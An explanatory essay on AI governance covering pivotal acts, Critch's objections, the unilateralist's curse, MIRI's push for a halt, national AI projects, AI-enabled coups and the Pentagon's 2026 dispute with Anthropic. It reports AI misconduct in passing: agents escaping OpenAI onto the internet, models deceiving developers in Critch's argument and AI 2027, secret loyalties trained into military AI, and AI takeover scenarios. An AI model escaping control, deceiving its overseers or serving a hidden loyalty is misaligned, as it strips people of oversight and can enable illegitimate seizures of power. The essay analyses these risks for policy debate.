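Yudkowsky defends the fourth premise by elimination. If people could stop every other project with their existing abilities, they could do it today. They can't, because their rivals oppose them and are about as capable. So they would need an AI that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves, and such an AI would be too capable to be harmless merely through weakness. A developer that builds only a harmless system, which Yudkowsky compares to a sponge, hasn't stopped the other projects.

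This is convincing for companies, which have no authority over one another. It is much less convincing for a government, which can close a laboratory on its own territory with a court order and a few police officers. Foreign laboratories are harder to reach, but governments can put pressure on them in ways no company can. The fourth premise therefore depends on the third, because stopping the others takes a superhuman AI only if the governments that could do it by ordinary means refuse to.

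The first premise also counts against the conclusion. If five rivals are less than two years behind, the leader has even less time than that to build a powerful system, make sure it is safe and use it. Closer rivals make the act more urgent but leave less time to prepare it.

Yudkowsky thought that every pivotal act that would work was outside the range of proposals people will discuss in public, so he used burning GPUs as an example he could disown. He meant it to slightly overestimate the power required. The example also serves as a test for alignment schemes, which aim to get an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Many of these schemes look clever until someone asks whether they would work on an AI powerful enough to burn the GPUs.

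Other suggestions include sabotaging rivals' computers, turning the public and the law against them through mass persuasion, threatening them until they stop, and creating sped-up digital copies of human thinkers who could monitor AI projects everywhere. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) describes a commercial version that Altman calls the "Eliezer plan", in which the dominant company uses its economic power to cut off competitors' access to chips. These acts differ a lot in how violent they are, but in each a single developer decides for everybody.

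The act's effect also has to last. Destroying every chip would achieve little if factories went on making new ones, so the developer would have to govern the world in this one respect, controlling or watching chip production for as long as the danger continued.

*AGI Ruin* mainly argues that nobody knows how to align an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act, and that developers would have to succeed on the first serious try, since a failure would kill everyone. Yudkowsky would accept a system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks the field is on course to miss even that low standard. He is therefore describing what a careful developer should do with a powerful system that really is safe. He isn't offering a plan, and his argument doesn't justify action by a developer that merely believes its system is safe. His standard also shows how far the proposal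 is from legitimacy, because the people who could die might want a say in whether to accept those odds.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, wrote a detailed case against pivotal acts in 2022. He had heard the argument for them from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But in the version he had heard, this happens if the first *group* allows the others to continue. Critch wanted to change this to "if the *world* allows" them to, because the original wording suggests that only the group can do anything about it.

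Critch doubted that the group would have so little outside help. He argued that a leading company will probably develop some surprising capabilities well before it has AGI. It can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and these outsiders can then help bring about regulation.

He argues mostly that the intention would harm a laboratory in the years before it could act. The laboratory would have to hire people who want, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions would stop wanting to work with them. As the laboratory grew, people who barely knew each other couldn't keep up a feeling of "us against the world", so they would start to suspect that new colleagues with ordinary opinions were disloyal to the plan. Once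 the laboratory had a powerful AI, the team would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut the project down, and people under that pressure are badly placed to judge whether their AI is safe.

Competitors would hear of a developer's plan to stop them, if only from staff who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and their safety, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. Critch expected them to become more desperate and take more risks. Each laboratory would also want to be first so that its own theory of safety would prevail. One of his readers added that a company that revealed it had AGI could expect the nearest state to seize it immediately.

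That such a plan would leak is easy to believe, since Infobae, in Argentina, had the story of Altman's staff talk within two weeks.

Critch wanted humanity to be able to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if a system escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely. But he objected to AI developers planning and building that capability themselves. Using an AI to invade other people's property is frightening even when the AI works as intended, and an AI used this way might also be deceiving its developers.

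### The rejoinder, and the pivotal process

In the comments, one reader objected that Critch had listed the drawbacks of one option without comparing it with the alternative. The reader wrote that the choice should depend on whether aiming for a unilateral act lowers the chance of extinction more than aiming for a joint one, and thought a single developer was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after everyone else had reacted to its intentions. As evidence, the reader cited gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter pathogens to make them more dangerous. The world still hadn't banned it, even though campaigners had frightening demonstrations and ready-made proposals. The reader expected AI to be harder to ban, because everybody knows what a plague looks like and no giant industry profits from gain-of-function research.

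The reader is right that the options have to be compared. Critch rightly replied that the comparison must include the consequences of intending a pivotal act, but he didn't make the comparison himself. The estimate of "several orders of magnitude" is based on little more than the failure to ban one kind of research. Another participant questioned whether acting alone was easier. After a pivotal act, every government would consider the developer an enemy, so the AI would have to hold off the world's armed forces or persuade governments to accept the act. It isn't obvious that building an AI that can do this safely is easier than convincing governments to regulate AI.

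Critch's alternative was a "pivotal process", in which many institutions and states bring about the same result piece by piece. One of his examples was an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become far more secure and a distributed network would physically shut down equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused. He said he had talked of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that vague descriptions make them sound harmless. The complaint is fair, because a network that can switch off computers anywhere gives its operators about as much power as a pivotal act would. Under Critch's scheme, though, many parties would have to agree while the network was being built, and any of them could object before it was finished. That would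 make the scheme more legitimate but also slower, and Yudkowsky's first premise implies that there isn't much time.

Another commenter in the discussion proposed that nobody should found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning developer that finds itself able to carry one out should do so. The developer should first weigh the risk that its own AI is unsafe against the risk that somebody worse gets there while it waits. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to think developers would be systematically biased in this calculation. There is a reason, and it applies even if no individual developer is biased.

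### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) derived the effect from a simple model. In the model, $N$ actors can each take some step alone. Nobody knows the step's true value for the common good, $V$. Each actor's estimate is $V$ plus an independent random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if its own estimate is positive.

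If the step is harmful, $V$ is negative, and an actor goes wrong when its error is larger than $-V$. With $F(x)$ as the probability that an error is no larger than $x$, this happens with probability

$$p = 1 - F(-V)$$

All $N$ actors hold back with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the probability that at least one of them takes the harmful step is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If ten actors each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging the step good, the probability that the harm occurs is $P = 1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The table gives the result for other numbers, including six actors, which represent Yudkowsky's first developer and the five that follow within two years.

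| Number of actors | Each wrong 1% of the time | Each wrong 5% of the time | Each wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 74% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |

The formula supports Yudkowsky's second premise. If each of six developers has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that its dangerous system is safe to run, the chance that at least one runs it is 74%, even if none of them is reckless or greedy. But the formula also applies to developers that want to save the world. Among those able to attempt a pivotal act, the one that does will tend to be the one that most overrates the safety of its own AI, or most underrates what governments might still do. An outsider who learns that a developer has decided to go ahead should therefore trust its judgement less.

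AI developers don't fit the model exactly. They read the same research, hire from the same pool and use similar methods, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. This lowers the chance that at least one goes wrong. If all ten always erred together, the chance would fall to 5%, but then none of them would notice the mistake. The model also assumes that the step is worth the same whoever takes it, whereas the value of a pivotal act depends on whether the developer's AI is safe and on what the developer does with its power afterwards. Finally, everyone in the model is an altruist, while real developers have investors and ambitions.

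Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent, because one party's mistake can block it. If ten parties each hold a veto, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a good step harmful, the step will be blocked about 40% of the time. Szilard's secrecy pact had this weakness, and so would an international halt that required the consent of every capable state.

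The curse is therefore a reason to adopt rules under which one party's mistake can't decide the outcome, but not a reason to require unanimity. If ten parties decide by majority, at least six have to make the same mistake, which happens about three times in a million if each has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent. Real errors aren't independent, so the advantage is smaller, though probably still large.

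### Remedies, and when they fail

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in such a situation should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The simplest way is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning first. This fails if they don't know who the others are, if they still disagree afterwards, or if sharing the information is itself the dangerous step. It is also harder with a pivotal act, because a developer that consulted its rivals would warn them that it planned to stop them.

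An actor can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone. It asks what the step is worth assuming that all the others have considered it and declined, since only then does its own decision matter. In the paper's example, true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse is not a flaw of agents in general, since those who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously. But the correction needs a rough count of the other actors and a numerical estimate of the step's value. A developer considering whether to disable the world's AI hardware would have little basis for estimating that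 value, and a team that had prepared for years would be tempted to choose a number that favors going ahead.

Failing that, actors can keep their opinions and let someone else decide. In the model, even letting the tallest person decide removes the bias, because a single person's errors are as likely to go one way as the other. More sensibly, actors can defer to existing law or hold a vote. They can also create a new procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

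Deferring to the law works badly across borders. If every developer obeys its own government, the governments decide what is allowed, and the one with the most favourable view of a dangerous step is the most likely to permit it. Giving governments the decision reduces the number of actors and makes the decision more legitimate, but it doesn't solve the unilateralist's curse unless the governments also bind one another.

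Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but never tried because they thought the step was a bad idea. A vote among AI developers would be badly skewed in this way, because people who thought nobody should build such systems mostly didn't start AI companies. It would also leave out the millions of people who would be affected.

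Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle, which is that lone dissenters brought about much of what people now regard as progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as evidence against the whole principle. In their own paper, Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good.

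Ellsberg's example doesn't support pivotal acts in any event. He gave other people information and let them decide what to do about it, whereas a pivotal act takes a decision away from them.

A pivotal act also lacks the safeguards that make many other unilateral actions tolerable. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, even if competitors would reject it, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where no later stage catches the mistake, and he names future AI as a case of all three.

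### From a lone developer to a government halt

Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation he co-founded in 2000, no longer put their hopes in a single developer. MIRI first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that its latest research push had "largely failed". But until about 2023 MIRI still had more hope for solutions that relied on an aligned AI than for an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement seemed so obvious.

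The emphasis moved in 2023, and MIRI (2024) gave two reasons in a January 2024 strategy update. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than it had expected. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum attended by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

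MIRI's new priority was to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that public communication and policy change now came first.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a note to the update. She wrote that research remained MIRI's greater strength and that she expected more from influencing decision makers at the laboratories than from regulation in the next few years. A reader objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, which is weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. Much of the case for a halt depends on the claim that it is. A defender of the new strategy wrote in the same discussion that he would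 be much less keen on government intervention if he did not believe alignment would come too late.

Yudkowsky's later proposals still involved force. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME, he wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. He had moved the decision to use force from a company to states acting under an agreement, which answers the objection about legitimacy much better than the one about danger.

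In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for a worldwide halt. Its online supplement rejects any leading role for AI companies. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* (2025), part of that supplement, argues that a plan is unworkable if it fails when Sam Altman refuses to cooperate. It adds that Altman couldn't save the world even if he tried. If he moved to shut OpenAI down, the company and its partner Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and if OpenAI did close, another developer would build the dangerous system. *AGI Ruin* started from the same premise, that another developer would build it, but drew the opposite conclusion about who should act.

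One worry is that a halt gives governments too much power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, also in the supplement, replies that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add little to their power. Governments wouldn't be allowed to build superintelligence either. This answer is reasonable so long as training a frontier AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which a government can find without watching ordinary people. The supplement concedes that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop unless governments also stop progress in chips and algorithms. Enforcement would then be far more intrusive, so the case for a mild halt weakens with each year of delay.

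*The Problem*, which MIRI published in 2024 and revised in December 2025, still predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Recent events haven't made a careful lone developer easier to imagine, either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and soon reached the internet. By its account, OpenAI didn't admit even part of what had happened until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the episode was much worse than the company's first announcements had implied. A company that loses track of its own agents for weeks can't credibly vouch for an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else's.

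## Proposals for a single national AI project

While Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, others who distrust AI companies want the country where those companies are based to take over development. They propose a national project, a single programme owned or directed by the state to build the most advanced AI. Its supporters range from people who want to beat China to people who want to expropriate billionaires.

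### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single national AI project in June 2024. *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected officials to react late and then all at once, as they did to Covid in March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. As of December 2026, no such project exists, though his deadline hasn't passed.

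Leopold Aschenbrenner presents a government AI project mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the least bad option, partly because of espionage. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that foreign spies could easily steal a developer's research methods, which thousands of employees knew, as well as its model weights. He estimates that stealing the methods would help China as much as having ten times more computing power.

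A security expert whom Aschenbrenner cites thought that China, if it made this its top priority, could probably still steal a model's weights even after a private company's crash security programme. In the expert's view, reducing the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project. Data centres would need to be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers would work in sealed rooms, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. A company can't vet its staff the way an intelligence agency can, or threaten leakers with prison. It also has a commercial reason to do too little. If security slows research by 10%, a company that adopts it when its competitors don't will fall behind, even though the country would be better off if they all did.

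Aschenbrenner's other main reason is that democracies shouldn't let company heads command superintelligence, just as they don't let them command nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He adds that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. By contrast, he argues, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries.

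Aschenbrenner also doubts that competing companies could slow down together. Their leaders might have to decide within days, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run for three months while China caught up. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks start-ups would handle it worse.

### Does security require state ownership?

The espionage argument has held up fairly well, since Anthropic conceded in August 2026 that it couldn't stop the most sophisticated state-backed attackers. But it is a much better argument for government help with security than for government ownership, because officials could vet a private company's staff and guard its buildings, or require it to meet a military standard.

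Some people are already trying to protect private developers this well. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the co-leader of a task force of about 40 people from across the industry said it aims to give American AI companies the option of reaching level five, the top of RAND's security scale, within three years. The task force may not succeed, and companies may not take the option. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security good enough to stop a state would slow research a lot, including safety research. It would slow a national project in the same way.

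Government ownership would not make the hardware trustworthy either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing components could have Chinese trojan horses hidden in its data centres. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years, and most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan. The US government also has a mixed record on security. Aschenbrenner lists the theft of 22 million of its security clearance files among the successes of foreign spies, and Stalin's spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

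### The calls of 2026

In June 2026 Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, noted that Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model had revived talk of nationalisation. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and senior Trump administration officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares in them or a cut of their profits.

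The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) went further that autumn in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. He cited an Anthropic researcher who thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade but stayed in his job. Ackerman wrote that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

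Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout, and one pointed out that France had paid owners huge sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He considers control of AI a question of sovereignty, which "the people must win". He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State", because the act would give the president more power over AI, while the people would have only indirect influence through elections.

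Thierer rejects all of these proposals. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies outright, from "soft" forms such as shareholdings and profit-sharing. He thinks both replace the market with political decisions. In his view, competition lets people discover which products and technical approaches work, whereas under public ownership officials would choose which firms and technologies to support. He also fears for free speech. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

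Thierer's argument is persuasive about ordinary products, which customers can compare and abandon, but less so about a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it fails, because markets discover what works partly by letting things fail. The argument therefore depends on whether regulation can prevent such a failure. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow, because the dangerous period may last about a year and the facts would change every week.

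### Routes to state control

The most direct way to create a single national project is for the government to buy or seize the AI companies. Buying them would be very expensive. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so courts would probably block Ackerman's version. Neither method would require the staff to stay.

A government could also monopolise computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how the Defense Production Act might permit this. Under the act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government directed enough chips and data centres to its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, although the other companies would remain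 privately owned. The War Production Board did the same with graphite in 1942, on a much smaller scale. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Aschenbrenner expects the state to work mainly through contracts. The AI companies, data centre owners and the government would form a joint venture, which the Defense Department would deal with much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would agree to merge "voluntarily", a word he puts in ironic quotation marks. He notes that private companies would have an unusually large role for a project to build a weapon of mass destruction. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

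A public stake is the mildest of these routes, and it mostly concerns ownership. The state could receive half of a company's profits without deciding what its models do, or it could use its votes to appoint directors. Either way, the state would earn more when the company grew faster, so it would have a financial reason to regulate the company less strictly.

Officials may not need a formal step to begin taking control. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from March 2025, describes a scenario in which "a couple of guys" visit each leading company and ask to follow its progress, with an implied threat of prosecution under export law. The government could then increase its control as AGI came closer. The scenario is politically plausible, but its legal claims are weakly supported, since the author admits to having no expertise in law and relied on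 chatbots for the relevant statutes.

### What a safe national project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but she suggests ways to make such a project less dangerous. Her main proposal is a board of civilian technical experts whose decisions bind the project. The scientists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 had no such power. She would model appointments on the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five members of that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

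Before the project trained a large model, trained it further, used it internally or gave it new permissions, its technical teams would have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the step is safe. The project could take the step only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025. If the board applied its standard strictly, the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

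Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run at once, as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. The employee would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt, but only through a designated person on site, because a data centre isolated from outside networks can't have a remote switch.

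Hastings-Woodhouse wants an emergency system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, like the one the American government has had for urgent intelligence since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time urgent reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also proposes a channel through which employees can dissent anonymously, and separate teams to audit the project and estimate its risks. Another group would develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI, so that the United States could still choose such an agreement.

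A national project would have one clear advantage over companies, because it could set a single threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful domestic competitor would carry on. But the board would judge only whether training or using a model is technically safe, and others would decide what to do with it. Hastings-Woodhouse says that the concentration of power deserves serious attention but leaves it outside her scope. A system that passed all her checks and did exactly what its operators wanted could still help a president stay in office illegally.

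### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single project with several. They find it very unclear which would be better, but tentatively guess that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power.

Merging the Western projects would reduce racing between them and weaken the unilateralist's curse. If six developers each had a 20% chance of mistakenly running a dangerous system, a merger would cut the chance that at least one does so from 74% to 20%, or to 36% if China had a project that was equally likely to err. The gain would be smaller if developers tended to make the same mistakes. Hadshar and Davidson add that regulation could restrain competing companies, and that competition has some benefits for safety because companies scrutinise each other's systems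 and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Combining American computing power might lengthen it, and a country that is further ahead can more easily pause when its systems become dangerous. But a large bureaucracy might innovate less, and China might centralise as well or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, however long its lead.

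The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more attractive target, so foreign spies would attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it could have more buildings and employees to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep the weights from small states and terrorists than from China, which would have the means and a very strong motive to steal them.

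Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would probably become closely tied to the White House, because a single president would supervise it. Designers could add checks and balances, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them. Competitors would be harder to ignore because they would have their own AI.

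They name several ways they could be wrong, including their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Anyone who thinks this risk is much higher, as Yudkowsky does, has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for fewer developers who could make a fatal mistake. But this is worthwhile only if the single project is willing to stop developing AI.

They also dispute Aschenbrenner's claim that a national project is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and each still cover its costs. The government will almost certainly want to be involved, but it can do this through contracts and partnerships with several companies. To stop the leading company from pulling too far ahead, the government could require that company to sell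 competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

### How AI removes a check on whoever commands it

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey the order to occupy parliament, and officials have to keep collecting taxes for the new rulers. If enough of them refuse, stall or warn the public, the attempt fails. Their resistance can save a democracy even after its courts and legislature have given way.

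AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would end this dependence on them. Soldiers have their own consciences and families among the public, so some will refuse an illegal order that others obey. But a million copies of one AI model would probably all respond in much the same way, and whether they refused would depend on how a few people had decided to train the model.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report of April 2025. They describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could openly deploy AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a system. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade on a scale their opponents couldn't match.

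A president already lawfully commands the armed forces and could order that military AI put the president's instructions above the constitution. The head of an AI company has no army but controls how the models are trained, and could give them a hidden loyalty before the army buys them. Aschenbrenner thinks it quite plausible that the head of a private AI company could overthrow the US government, and adds that this wouldn't require the employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work.

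He concludes that the government should take over. But the same reasoning weakens his case for trusting the government, because that case relies partly on generals refusing illegal orders. If machines replace the people under those generals, a president needs far fewer people to agree, and if they replace the generals too, refusal depends entirely on how the machines were trained. A national project would also put the army's commander and the people who train the AI in one organisation. With several companies, a rival at least has the skill to find a hidden loyalty in another company's AI and a commercial reason to reveal it.

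AI might make coups harder instead. Developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. But people outside the chain of command would need a way to confirm that it refuses and that nobody has secretly retrained it. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules against AI helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of capabilities. The danger also depends on armies and ministries replacing their people with AI, and a legislature could forbid that for the most sensitive jobs while it still had the power.

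### The committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes companies and the government sharing control of AI. After China steals the weights of the best model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, the US government becomes more closely involved. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials then learns that OpenBrain's newest AI may be deceiving its developers. In one ending, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

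After the vote, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-best American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. This is legally possible in the scenario because the heads of those companies accept token payments and file no lawsuits in return for joining the project. The company heads and officials then share power under the president.

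OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that is safe in the sense that it does what the committee wants. The committee uses it mostly for the public good, but nothing outside the committee compels it to. A footnote compares the committee's members to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners", people powerful enough to shape all later generations as they please. In October 2025 the team behind the scenario guessed that, if humanity avoids a takeover by AI, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a company head will use AI to become a dictator. The team considered a takeover by a small group an additional risk.

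The scenario exposes a weakness in the idea of a mixed committee, though it can't show that any of this will happen. Company heads and officials can stop each other from acting alone, but they share an interest in keeping everyone else out. *AI 2027* points out that those voting on whether to slow down stand to lose a lot of power by doing so. If two of the six had voted the other way, the race would have continued. The public would have had no say and would have known little about what the most advanced AI could do.

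### How a national project looks from abroad

A foreign government would probably see an American national project as an attempt to gain a permanent military advantage. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave some grounds for this view by recommending a Manhattan Project-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that descriptions like Aschenbrenner's help bring about the rivalry they claim to predict. If influential Americans say that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, Chinese officials who want a crash programme can quote them.

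Aschenbrenner wants to soften the effect by offering other countries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them with superintelligence, provided they don't build their own. Democratic allies would get a closer partnership, like the wartime pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, so that precedent is not reassuring. China would have even less reason to rely on an American promise, especially one it couldn't enforce once the United States had superintelligence.

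Supporters of a national project can reply that private American projects look no safer to a rival. Aschenbrenner expects AGI development to be part of national defence "whether nominally private or not". Chinese planners know about the Defense Production Act, and they have to assume that Washington would commandeer a decisive system as soon as it appeared. In *AI 2027*, China builds its giant data centre and steals the weights while OpenBrain is still a private company. Several private companies might even look worse to Beijing, since any one of them could lose control of its AI and no single person could order them all to stop.

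This reply is largely right about ownership, but an announced project would still change some things. It would turn a possible threat into a declared policy, and officials whose budgets and careers depended on winning would resist a pause. It could also make an agreement easier, because a government can commit its own project to limits and let inspectors in without first having to force private companies to accept them. Letting foreign inspectors in would be hard, though, if the project had been built to keep out foreign spies. Whether a rival felt threatened would therefore depend less on who owned the project than on whether its declared aim was to win and whether foreigners could check what it was doing.

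## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use, 2026

A government can also leave a developer in private hands and demand that it lift the limits on its models. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded this of Anthropic. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws.

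### The contract and the ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

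In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, and it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the ones on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet run lethal weapons reliably on its own. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon remove Claude if it preferred another supplier.

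Fox News reported that a Pentagon spokesman denied the department wanted mass surveillance or weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides were arguing more about who could rule out such uses than about any planned operation.

Two incidents made the dispute worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a December meeting Anthropic had suggested the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer would understandably hate the idea. Then an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department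 that the company did not object to the use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

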